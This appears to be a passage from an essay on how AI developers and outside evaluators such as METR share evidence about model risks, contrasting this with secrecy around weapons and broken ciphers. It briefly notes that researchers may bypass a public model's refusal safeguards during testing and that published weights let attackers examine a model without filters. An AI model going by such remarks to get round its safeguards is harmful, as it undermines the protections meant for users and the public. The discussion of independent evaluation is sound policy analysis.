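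Withholding the methods was easier to justify than a pause because most defenders do not need the methods. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how the old version might fail. The announcement still created an idea hazard, since attackers learned from it that a weakness exists. But without the announcement, the bank would have had no reason to hurry the replacement.

Outsiders cannot check the reassurance, so they cannot tell whether "no immediate threat" means the threat is ten years away or one. Someone who had completely broken a cipher could prove it without revealing the method by solving a public challenge that nobody else can solve. The companies cannot do this yet because, according to VandeHei, they have not cracked current encryption and only think they plausibly could with enough computing power. They could instead let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings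 and publish a joint opinion on how urgent the danger is.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI, which makes it easier to share in some ways and harder in others. Anthropic could give six METR staff access by agreement, and it could admit a foreign expert without changing any law, unless the evidence included government secrets. But companies have no equivalent of the rule that automatically releases most US records after 25 years. A company can delete its files when the law no longer requires it to keep them, or lose them in a bankruptcy. It also has mixed incentives, because it gains from looking safe to regulators and from looking powerful to investors.

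AI models also change within months, while a nuclear weapon design stays dangerous for decades. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days later. A yearly panel report would be even further behind. But the rapid change also makes later disclosure safer, because many details stop being hazardous once a company has fixed a weakness or withdrawn a model. The company could release those details after a year or two. Details about biology or weapons design would remain dangerous, since an attacker could use them without the model.

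The most important difference is that outsiders can test a released model, whereas no independent scientist can test a warhead. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the company's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports since the model's release that the model had automated any key field.

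Outside testing has limits, particularly for weapons. The public version of a model usually refuses dangerous questions, so a test of it measures the safeguards and the model together. Researchers who bypass the safeguards might break the company's terms or the law. Outsiders also cannot test models that a company keeps private, such as the one that Anthropic's August report calls Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone, including an attacker, can examine the model without filters.
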